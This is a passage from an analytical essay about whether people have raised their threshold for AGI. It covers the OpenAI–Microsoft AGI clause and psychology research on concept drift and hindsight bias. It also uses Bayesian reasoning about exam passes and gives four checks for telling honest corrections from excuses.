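- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

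Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the verdict on AGI. They would last through 2032 and include models made after AGI, so Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration than before.

The Decoder criticised the companies for not publishing criteria for the panel or saying who would sit on it. Without this information, an outsider could not tell whether the threshold had become stricter or only the people judging it had changed. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

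Two months later they removed the link between payments and AGI. Under an amendment announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI said it wanted to make the partnership simpler and more predictable. Its announcement does not mention the clause or the panel, but Willison infers from the new wording that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. When Brockman declared the AGI era four months later, no payment or licence in the published terms depended on whether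 AGI had been reached.

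## Why people raise the threshold

Companies and researchers publish their definitions of AGI, so anyone can see when the wording changes. But a private person's threshold can move without anyone noticing, including that person. Most of the psychological evidence on such changes comes from short experiments on related questions, such as what makes people human or whether a dot is blue.

### What people say makes them human

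When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and moved on to what AI couldn't yet do. People tend to define their own group by contrast with others, and Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become one of those other groups.

Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023) describes how researchers tested this. The researchers listed ten attributes that people seemed to share with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported the division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute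 was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect", but it differs from the reclassifying of abilities that Tesler complained about. They had expected people who read about AI to rate logic, language and the other shared attributes lower, which would have been closer to Tesler's complaint, but this did not happen.

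The question was also about being human, not about being intelligent. A reader might come to think that love matters more to being human and still accept that a machine that cannot love is as intelligent as she is. Her threshold for AGI would rise only if she expected AGI to have whatever makes people human.

The result seems fairly solid. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, in which telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. But they ran all of these experiments themselves, and each compared groups at one moment, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. They also collected the data before ChatGPT came out, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

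*AI-induced dehumanization* reports almost the opposite reaction. People attributed a humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional skills, and then judged actual people to be less human. They saw a contrast between people and machines when the machines had abilities that no person has. Whether AI makes people insist on their differences from machines may therefore depend on which abilities the AI has.

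### Blue dots

Recent experience can also change a standard, even when nobody feels threatened. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the rest, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6%, and as blue dots became rare, these students began to call some shades blue that they had earlier rejected. The same thing happened in later versions when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked participants to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent.

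Levari and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which better matches AI, because impressive performances by machines have become more common. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the 22 students in this version began to reject shades they had earlier called blue. If people judge machines in the same way, a machine-written essay that looked intelligent in 2019, when most machine writing was clumsy, would look ordinary in 2026. Small mistakes might also start to look serious once serious ones became rare.

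This analogy could fail. The researchers also found that people's concepts of a threatening face and an unethical research proposal widened as examples became rare, but they used only dots to test whether concepts narrow as examples become common. Dots also vary along a single scale, while AI systems are good at some things and bad at others. A more direct experiment would have people rate the same machine answers after seeing a series of either weak or strong ones.

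Feedback also affects how people's concepts shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 51 people who judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. Participants' concept of blue widened, as before, when they never learned whether they were right, but narrowed when they found out after every dot. The researchers think that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that many of their mistakes now come from wrongly saying "blue" and become more cautious.

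Programmers get this kind of feedback when their software passes or fails its tests, but people judging whether a machine is intelligent get none, so their judgement may drift more easily. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first practised with feedback showed no drift after the feedback stopped. Agreed examples of AGI might steady people's judgement in the same way, but people disagree about which examples to use.

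### What people remember expecting

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on what is now called hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. He had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different results. Each group tended to think the result it had heard had been likely from the start. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

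Someone who knew in 2023 that language models could pass hard exams would therefore tend to think that she had expected this in 2018. Patel said the opposite, that it would have amazed him. Hindsight bias in its usual form is thus no reason to think that he exaggerated. (He might have done so for other reasons, for instance because a large surprise makes a better question for a guest.)

Hindsight bias is more of a problem for sceptics who remember never having thought much of exams. By 2023 they had seen models do well on exams and still fail at ordinary work, which makes the weakness of exams seem to have been obvious all along. Some of them may have raised their threshold and forgotten the old one. This suspicion doesn't apply to Brooks, because there is a record of when he made his remarks on the Turing test.

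### Learning how a machine works

Turing wrote in a 1948 report, cited in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. If so, we would expect people to attribute less intelligence to language models after learning how they work.

Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this at Princeton in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). In November 2024 they recruited 470 Americans with no special knowledge of computing. Some participants watched no video. The others watched one of three short videos, which explained how a language model produces text, described what such models are useful for, or presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental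 capacities, such as reasoning, having intentions and feeling tired.

The video about companions raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video about how models work did not lower the ratings. A second experiment in August 2025, with 604 new participants, showed the same pattern.

Learning how the models work did make people more careful. In the second experiment, participants answered factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta, which contradicted itself in half of its answers. Participants overall accepted 62% of these contradictory answers, while those who had watched the video about how models work accepted 57%.

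This is consistent with Turing's view that being able to predict a machine's behavior removes the impression of intelligence. Someone who has read ELIZA's script can predict its replies, but a short lesson on language models does not help anyone predict theirs. Even a researcher who knows exactly how a model calculates the next word usually cannot predict its answer to a hard question. If Turing was right, people may find it harder to explain away a language model than a chess program.

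*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people cannot simply switch off the impression of a mind, and that some resist it better than others. Two people with the same technical knowledge might then disagree about whether a system is AGI because one of them gets a stronger impression of a mind from talking to it.

Most of the researchers who answered the survey in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) did not accept the word "intelligence" for current systems. This result fits Turing's expectation that experts would explain away machine intelligence. But the respondents may have had a demanding idea of intelligence long before language models appeared, so the survey does not show that they raised their threshold.

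### Poems, songs and intimate conversation

People seem to value creative work less when they think a machine made it. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports research that found this bias for writing and found it very hard to overcome. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 listeners, that used the same music throughout. Listeners appreciated it less when the researchers attributed it to AI, especially if they regarded creativity as uniquely human. That would fit with defending a belief, but they may simply have felt that music has less to express when it doesn't come from anyone's experience. According to the review, the result may not hold for other music or other listeners.

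Something similar happens with emotional skills. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in written conversations designed to create a friendship quickly. People or a language model had written the replies in advance. In the more personal conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only if they were told the AI was human.

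People in these experiments marked down a particular poem, song or conversation, but this does not show that anyone has stopped thinking that poetry takes intelligence. Evidence for that would have to come from people who treated a good poem as proof of intelligence until machines could write one.

Arithmetic is a better historical case. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), numerical calculation was prominent in intelligence tests such as L. L. Thurstone's of 1938, and lost importance as calculating machines developed. The paper argues that we reserve the word "intelligence" for exceptional abilities, so an ability that almost anyone can get from a machine stops qualifying. This explains the change for arithmetic well, but it does not explain why so many people still want AGI to have common sense and to remember what it did yesterday, since neither ability is exceptional in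 people.

### Getting used to it

In both of their experiments, Chen and colleagues at Princeton asked about five cognitive capacities: reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things and having intelligence. The average rating fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, although models had improved. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

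The two samples consisted of different people, whom the researchers had selected by slightly different rules, so the fall does not show that any individual came to think less of language models. Familiarity can also mean either learning more about a model or habituation, in which a reaction fades through repetition without any new information. Some participants in the second experiment gave their ratings after working with Theta, a model that gave wrong or self-contradictory answers three-quarters of the time. Among those who had watched the video about useful tasks, the cognitive ratings were lower after this experience (4.79 against 5.33). These participants had learned that the model was bad and adjusted their opinion.

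Habituation can explain why a model stops feeling extraordinary after a month, but it is not a reason to deny that the model is intelligent. Few passengers still marvel at being in the air, but none of them doubts that aeroplanes fly. Habituation could still change the verdict of people who judge intelligence by their own amazement, and some people probably do judge it that way.

### The judges' motives

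Many people who say whether AGI has arrived have something to gain from their answer. A company that announces AGI gets attention, which may help it raise money but may also attract regulators. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft gave the two companies opposite interests in the answer. A critic who has long argued that language models are a dead end can protect their reputation by raising the threshold each time the models improve. Someone who wants to alarm the public may prefer a low threshold, because a danger that has already arrived is hard to ignore. Worley wrote his post partly to raise such alarm.

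We can only guess how much these motives change what people believe. Evidence can also outweigh them, as it seems to have done when Hofstadter publicly gave up his old view of AI.

There is better evidence that reports of what experts think influence other people's views. In a pilot study for Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), 331 people in Britain read one of two texts. One said that experts expected AI to exceed human intelligence, perhaps soon. The other said that experts considered chatbots unintelligent and thought they were only repeating words. Participants then rated how intelligent AI would be in the near future. The first group's average was 6.13 out of 7, and the second group's was 4.21. The difference is very large, but some participants may just have repeated what they had read. The study also had no group that read neither text, so one cannot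 tell which text had more effect.

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* describes an experiment in which everyone used the same chatbot, but the researchers told some people that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had none. This affected how empathetic and effective people found the chatbot. A confident statement from a company or a critic may therefore change how intelligent a system seems to people who then try it.

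### Too much credit

ELIZA's users confided in it, so people are not simply reluctant to credit machines with anything. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that we assume there is a mind behind fluent language because, for most of history, anything that could hold a conversation was a person. This assumption makes a machine seem to reach a given threshold sooner than it does.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. On average, they rated the AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants, and ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The same person may attribute more or less to AI depending on the question, and may attribute more to it in the middle of a conversation than when filling in a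 questionnaire.

### A higher threshold or less surprise

The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Threshold for AGI | Surprise at what machines do |
|---|---|---|
| People defend what makes them special | Rises, towards things machines lack | May stay strong, since the threat depends on it |
| Good performances become common | Rises, perhaps unnoticed | Fades |
| Intelligence means exceptional ability | Rises as abilities become cheap | Fades |
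| People can explain and predict the machine | Rises if they then dismiss the ability itself | Fades |
| Hindsight bias | Need not move, but people forget that it was ever lower | Fades, even in memory |
| Habituation | Need not move | Fades |
| Judges have something to gain | Rises or falls, depending on the judge | Need not change |
| Fluent language suggests a mind | Need not move, but seems easier to reach | May grow |

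The definitions of AGI that researchers and companies have proposed since 2019 mostly require the ability to do paid work, remember and learn. If people raised the threshold mainly to defend human uniqueness, one would expect these definitions to stress humour, love and morality instead. Machines were bad at paid work, memory and learning too, but these are hardly the abilities that people in Santoro and Monin's experiments most wanted to reserve for humans.

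Researchers could easily test the explanation from the coloured dots by showing Claude 2's answers from 2023 to people who mostly see the work of much better models, and to others who have hardly used AI. If people judge AI the way they judged the dots, the first group should find the same answers less intelligent.

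## When a changed threshold is justified

None of these psychological causes makes a higher threshold wrong. A lawyer who resents a machine for passing the bar exam may still be right that the exam reveals little about the machine. That depends on why the exam reveals anything about people.

### What an exam shows about a person

Law graduates who pass the bar exam can usually do many things it doesn't test, such as following a case for months, remembering what a client told them last week, and noticing when they have misread a document. This is partly because people use many of the same abilities for the exam and for these tasks, and partly because those who can't do these tasks rarely reach the exam, since they drop out of law school or never apply. A language model learns from text instead of going through law school. That text may include old exam questions and the books they draw on,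 but training on it doesn't necessarily enable the model to follow a case for months.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that intelligence tests rely on proxies. When the Paris schools asked Alfred Binet to identify children who needed extra help, he and Theodore Simon could not measure intelligence directly, so they looked for things that go with it, such as vocabulary. Clever children tend to know more words, but a test of English vocabulary is useless for a child who grew up speaking Spanish, and a model's vocabulary depends on what its designers gave it. Practice also weakens the link between test scores and intelligence. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises SAT scores by 115 points, and a model has access to far more practice material than anyone could memorise in that time.

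*Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI, adds that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Language models are not part of that population, so researchers would have to check again that the score means the same thing for a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes such a check, in which scores from tests of the same ability should agree with each other and agree less with scores from tests of different abilities.

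The few checks so far are not encouraging. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in practical tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and some of the models that behaved worst looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires. These questionnaires tested attitudes, though, and exam scores might predict performance better. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, says that researchers have done less to validate tests of ability. It cites Ullman, who tested models on stories about what a character believes, much like Amodei's story of Mary and Chuck, and found that they often fail after slight changes to the story. A person who understood the original story would rarely have trouble with the altered one.

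### The argument in numbers

Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. In one of his examples, two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try every arrangement and answer no. A person might notice that both missing squares were the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. This insight also works for larger boards, but an examiner who sees only the answer "no" can't tell whether the solver used it.

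It would be the same fallacy to conclude that a system is general because it passed an exam that a general system would pass. A pass can still be good evidence of generality, though it is not proof. The less often systems that are not general pass, the stronger that evidence is. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a pass should change the probability that the system is general.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that before the exam there is a 5% chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 would be general, and 45 of those would pass.

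| | If other systems pass 2% of the time | If other systems pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass, out of 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Other systems that pass, out of 950 | 19 | 570 |
| Chance that a system that passed is general | 45 ÷ 64, about 70% | 45 ÷ 615, about 7% |

The exam and the idea of what makes a system general are the same in both columns. But someone who believed the 2% figure in 2018 could reasonably have expected to say "probably AGI" after a pass, while someone who believed the 60% figure in 2023 could reasonably be unimpressed by one. A person who moved from the first view to the second has changed her mind about what non-general machines can do, without raising her standard for generality.

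In the second column, a pass is still evidence, though weak, since it raises the probability from 5% to 7%. So Roitblat goes too far when he says that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. The starting probability also matters a great deal. Someone who initially gave the system an even chance of being general would put the chance at 60% after a pass, even with the higher pass rate for other systems. Two people can therefore agree that a pass is weak evidence and still disagree about whether the machine is general.

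### Whether the argument is circular

The weak point is the change from 2% to 60%. Nobody can directly observe how often systems that are not general pass the bar exam, because that requires knowing which systems are not general. A sceptic who is sure that no existing machine is general will count every pass as evidence that non-general machines can pass. Each pass then raises the sceptic's estimate of the pass rate for such machines, so no exam could change the sceptic's mind.

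*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Second Thoughts, has an example that comes close to this. According to the post, almost anyone five years earlier would have said that acing the Advanced Placement biology exam took substantial reasoning. GPT-4 did well on the exam, and the post concludes that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge must be enough. But the result could equally mean that GPT-4 was capable of substantial reasoning. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about GPT-4's reasoning from outside the exam.

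Such evidence can lower the probability without any change to the 2%. Claude 2 did well on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam but solved only about 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of general systems and 95% of other systems would do this badly on the software problems. Of the 64 systems that passed in the table's first column, about 2 of the 45 general ones and 18 of the 19 others would then do this badly. The chance that a system that passed is general would fall from 70% to about 11% if it did this badly.

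This reasoning starts with the figure that favours the machine, so it is not circular. A system that is probably not general has now passed the exam, which is a reason to revise that figure. Several similar passes would strengthen the case, but less than their number suggests, because Claude 2, GPT-4 and their rivals learned from much the same text in much the same way.

The result depends on how fair the second test is. Claude 2 could not run its code or look for the right files, and a capable person might also have done badly under those conditions. If a general system would do this badly 30% of the time instead of 5%, the probability that the tested system is general falls only to about 43%. The sceptic also has to choose the second test before knowing the result. A sceptic who tries a thousand tasks until the machine fails one learns very little, because the same search with any person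 would also find a task they can't do.

### Uneven abilities

A machine can pass an exam and fail at simpler work because its abilities are uneven. It may be far better than most people at one task and far worse at another, with no obvious link between how hard people find a task and how well the machine does it. Amodei gave Patel this explanation in 2023, adding that models pick up some skills that people don't, such as fluency in Base64, a way of encoding computer data as text, but learn nothing about how to move around a room.

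Later in the same interview, Patel asked why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single discovery. Even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much, he thought, would notice that two diseases share a symptom and that a cure for one might work for the other. Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. Patel based his expectation on people, who usually spend years thinking about what they read by the time they know that many facts. A model that has memorised the same facts has not necessarily thought about them.

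Forecasters who pictured intelligence as a single scale, like the one in Yudkowsky's diagram, could wrongly take a high exam score as a sign that AI would soon manage every easier task, or a silly mistake as a sign that hard exams were decades away. Those who understood that abilities were uneven would have drawn neither conclusion, but they would also have had much less evidence for their forecasts, since they could have used each result mainly to predict performance on similar tasks.

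*The AI Progress Paradox* suggests that the exams and benchmarks of 2023 had two features in common. Their tasks required no knowledge of a company or of what had happened before, so a new employee could have done any of them in her first five minutes at work. The tasks also consisted of parts that a qualified person could finish in a few minutes without revising. A model's mastery of many such tasks was therefore no reason to expect it to master work without these features, just as nobody would expect a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments to win the Tour de France.

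The way companies train models probably adds to the unevenness. Exams need an answer key, and so does much of the reinforcement learning that companies now use, because the model's attempts have to be scored. Abilities that are easy to test are therefore also easy to train. In his December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that companies spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and example answers for the abilities that benchmarks measure. That would raise the pass rate of systems that are not general, so there is reason to distrust exam scores even before deciding whether a system is general.

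When Patel put a similar point to him in February 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic trains a model on a wide variety of tasks so that it can handle others, not to teach it every skill. He recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices, and said it continued the pattern fairly well although it had never seen that exact problem. If he is right that training now generalises this way, good scores on trained tasks are better evidence of wider ability than Millidge's description implies.

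Unevenness is also a matter of degree. In 2023 Amodei saw models starting to make progress in every area, and he expected "the rising tide" to lift all of their abilities. A single scale may therefore work quite well for comparing successive language models, though it works much worse for comparing a model with a person.

### Patel's defence of moving the goalposts

In his 2025 essay, Patel concedes that critics are often right to accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, but argues that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified". He says AI companies had solved general understanding, learning a new task from a few examples, and reasoning, which people once considered the remaining obstacles to AGI, but AI still could not do most knowledge work. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI was too narrow.

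Patel now thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because a human employee doesn't need a specially built training programme every time a laboratory prepares its slides differently. He argues that most jobs contain a hundred small tasks like this one, and that they change from day to day.

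Patel gave Amodei an example from his own company. When Patel asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job. The task involves only reading and writing, so it should suit a language model perfectly. But he still hires people for it because they get better as they learn what he and his audience like, and he has found no way to help a model improve like that over several months.

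The usual reply is that developers keep adding whatever ability sceptics have just said is missing. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses to an earlier essay, from June 2025, in which Patel made the same argument. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought that a limit like this holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". His example was the discovery that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason at length before answering. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models can do this too, but they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples.

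Other missing abilities also appeared later. One gap discussed in Patel's 2025 interview with the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken was that no model had yet shown it could work on its own for a long time. By early 2026, according to Amodei, some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. The discoveries that Patel found lacking in 2023 have arrived too, at least in mathematics, where models have solved open problems. Roitblat had written in 2025 that models could not solve problems that needed insight and had no known answer. Those mathematical problems may not have needed insight, but by his own argument the solutions alone can't show whether they did.

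Amodei thought there was a good chance that developers would make AI that could learn on the job within a year or two. He also thought AI might not need that ability. A model can read a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and it learns from that text. In programming, it can pick up much of what a new employee would need months to learn by reading the existing code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what an employee knows is written down in the code.

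This record of success supports both Patel and his critics. If developers have supplied each missing ability so far, they will probably supply the next one. But the large-scale automation of office work people expected did not follow any of these advances, so it may not follow the next one either. Patel predicts that it won't. By 2030 he expects significant progress on learning on the job and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he also expects to be saying that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z".

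That prediction is candid but awkward for him. If he already expects to find some other ability missing once models can learn on the job, then he doesn't believe that learning on the job is all that separates them from AGI, and he should say so now. His definition of AGI avoids this problem because it is the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs and doesn't mention learning. Only his diagnosis of what is missing would change in 2030, and the definition could stay the same.

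His main evidence, that companies do not yet pay trillions of dollars a year for AI, is also weaker than he suggests. He expects AI companies to keep competing fiercely, which could push prices down close to the cost of running the models. Even AGI might then bring in far less than the wages of the people it could replace.

### Whether AGI has a threshold at all

All of this assumes there is a fact about whether a system is general. Some people think "AGI" is too vague for that, and that its threshold was never definite enough to be moved. Roitblat calls general intelligence an ill-structured problem, one with no definite test for whether it has been solved and no way to measure how much remains to be done.

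The term "AGI" is vague, but the vagueness matters only for systems between the clear cases. Similarly, no particular hair separates bald men from other men, yet many men are clearly bald and many clearly are not. Amodei said in 2026 that if anyone had built his "country of geniuses in a data center", "we would know it". At the other extreme, nobody thinks a pocket calculator is AGI.

"AGI" is harder to define than "bald" because it depends on many abilities, as "athletic" does. A sprinter and a weightlifter may both be athletic, and people can disagree about whether a darts champion is without misusing the word. Similarly, someone may not know how to weigh a model's knowledge of law against its inability to remember last week, and two people may weigh them differently without either being mistaken.

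One way to deal with a vague word is to check whether a statement stays true under every reasonable definition of the word. "Claude 2 was not AGI" does fairly well on this test, because Claude 2 met none of the main written standards of 2016 to 2020. But some looser definitions from the 2000s, and the claims some people made in 2023, could be read to include it. Whether the models of 2026 are AGI depends much more on the definition.

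The vagueness argument is partly right. Many people who seemed to raise their threshold between 2018 and 2023 probably had only a rough idea of AGI, which didn't settle whether a machine with Claude 2's mixture of abilities would count. Deciding that for the first time is different from reversing an earlier decision. But anyone who had named a definite test can't use this defence. Vagueness also makes self-deception easier, because a person with no definite standard can become stricter every year without contradicting herself.

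*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published by Second Thoughts two years after *The AI Progress Paradox* and written by the same person, ran into this problem. It admits, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." The writer considered memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but found all of them debatable. He could say only that there were still many things AI couldn't do. That position is honest, but it gives no way to tell when it has become false.

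Even Patel's definition is a fixed standard only if it specifies which year's jobs count, because jobs change. If AI takes over the routine half of an accountant's work, accountants will spend their time on the other half, and a machine that could have done the whole job in 2025 might be unable to do the job as it exists in 2030.

### Four checks

No single test separates an honest correction from an excuse, but four questions help.

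A changed threshold is easier to justify if someone pointed out the test's flaw before a machine passed, because an objection made that early can't be a reaction to the pass. The objection should also come from the person who is now using it, since someone has objected to every test. A late objection may still be sound, because some flaws are hard to see until a machine exploits them.

A new criterion that most people would fail requires more than human-level ability. It may still be a sensible requirement for a machine, but calling it the threshold for human-level ability would be inaccurate.

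Anyone who changes the criterion for AGI should write down the new one before the next AI system appears, in enough detail for a stranger to apply it. Otherwise they can change it again without anyone noticing.

Finally, a good criterion lets people predict something about real work. Someone who has correctly understood why an exam was misleading should be able to name in advance tasks outside the exam that the machine will fail, which someone who is only making excuses usually can't do.

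| Check | Chess, 1997 | Winograd schemas, 2019 | Bar exam, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named before the pass? | Not by Hofstadter, who had linked chess to general intelligence | Yes, by several researchers between 2011 and 2013 | Yes for tests in general, by Chollet in 2019 |
| Do typical people meet the new criterion? | Yes for ordinary conversation, no for writing good fiction | Yes | Yes for holding a job, no for 95% of knowledge-work jobs |
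| In writing? | Partly, in Hofstadter's dialogue of 1979 | Yes for WinoGrande, no for explaining answers | Yes, in OpenAI's Charter of 2018 |
| Does it predict real work? | Yes, Deep Blue was useless for anything else | Hardly tested | Yes, for Claude 2 |

People were right to give up chess as a test, although many did so late. Chess programs had been approaching the world champion's level for decades without learning to do anything else, so the flaw was visible well before Kasparov lost. Bringsjord's proposal to test machines on creative writing does badly on the second check, because few people can write good fiction, and those who can't are no less generally intelligent for it.

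The sceptics about Winograd schemas have the best record on the first check. Those who also wanted programs to explain their answers had identified a real weakness, but it showed up only on another test. That weakness is little evidence about whether a program that understands pronouns can answer a customer's letter. The replacement test, WinoGrande, had much the same problem as the original. A fixed, written criterion that ordinary people can meet can therefore still measure the wrong thing.

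The bar exam was hardly a threshold for AGI in the first place, since none of the main forecasts and definitions from 2016 to 2020 treated it as a sign of AGI. People who had privately considered exams decisive, as Patel says he did, had good reason to change their minds. Amodei told him in August 2023 that models could not reliably correct their errors or carry out long tasks. Two months later, SWE-bench confirmed this for Claude 2 on real programming work. But this reason does not automatically extend to later models. Someone who dismisses a 2026 model's exam results has to show that this model also fails at long tasks, which is now much harder to do.

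Patel's later standard passes two of the checks, because he put it in writing and it is about real work. He has also made predictions about such work that others can verify. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI that learns on the job as well as people do by 2032. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that both would come sooner.

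It fails the other two. Patel says he saw that his old definition was too narrow only after models had come close to meeting it. And no person can do 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Most people can do one or two, after years of training. A system that met Patel's standard could replace nearly the whole office workforce, which would be worth knowing about but is far above the "human level" he spoke of in 2023. A closer standard would be whether a system can learn an ordinary office job in the few months a company allows a new employee. Most office workers have done this at least once. The models Patel was using in early 2026 could not do it, if his experience with transcripts is typical.
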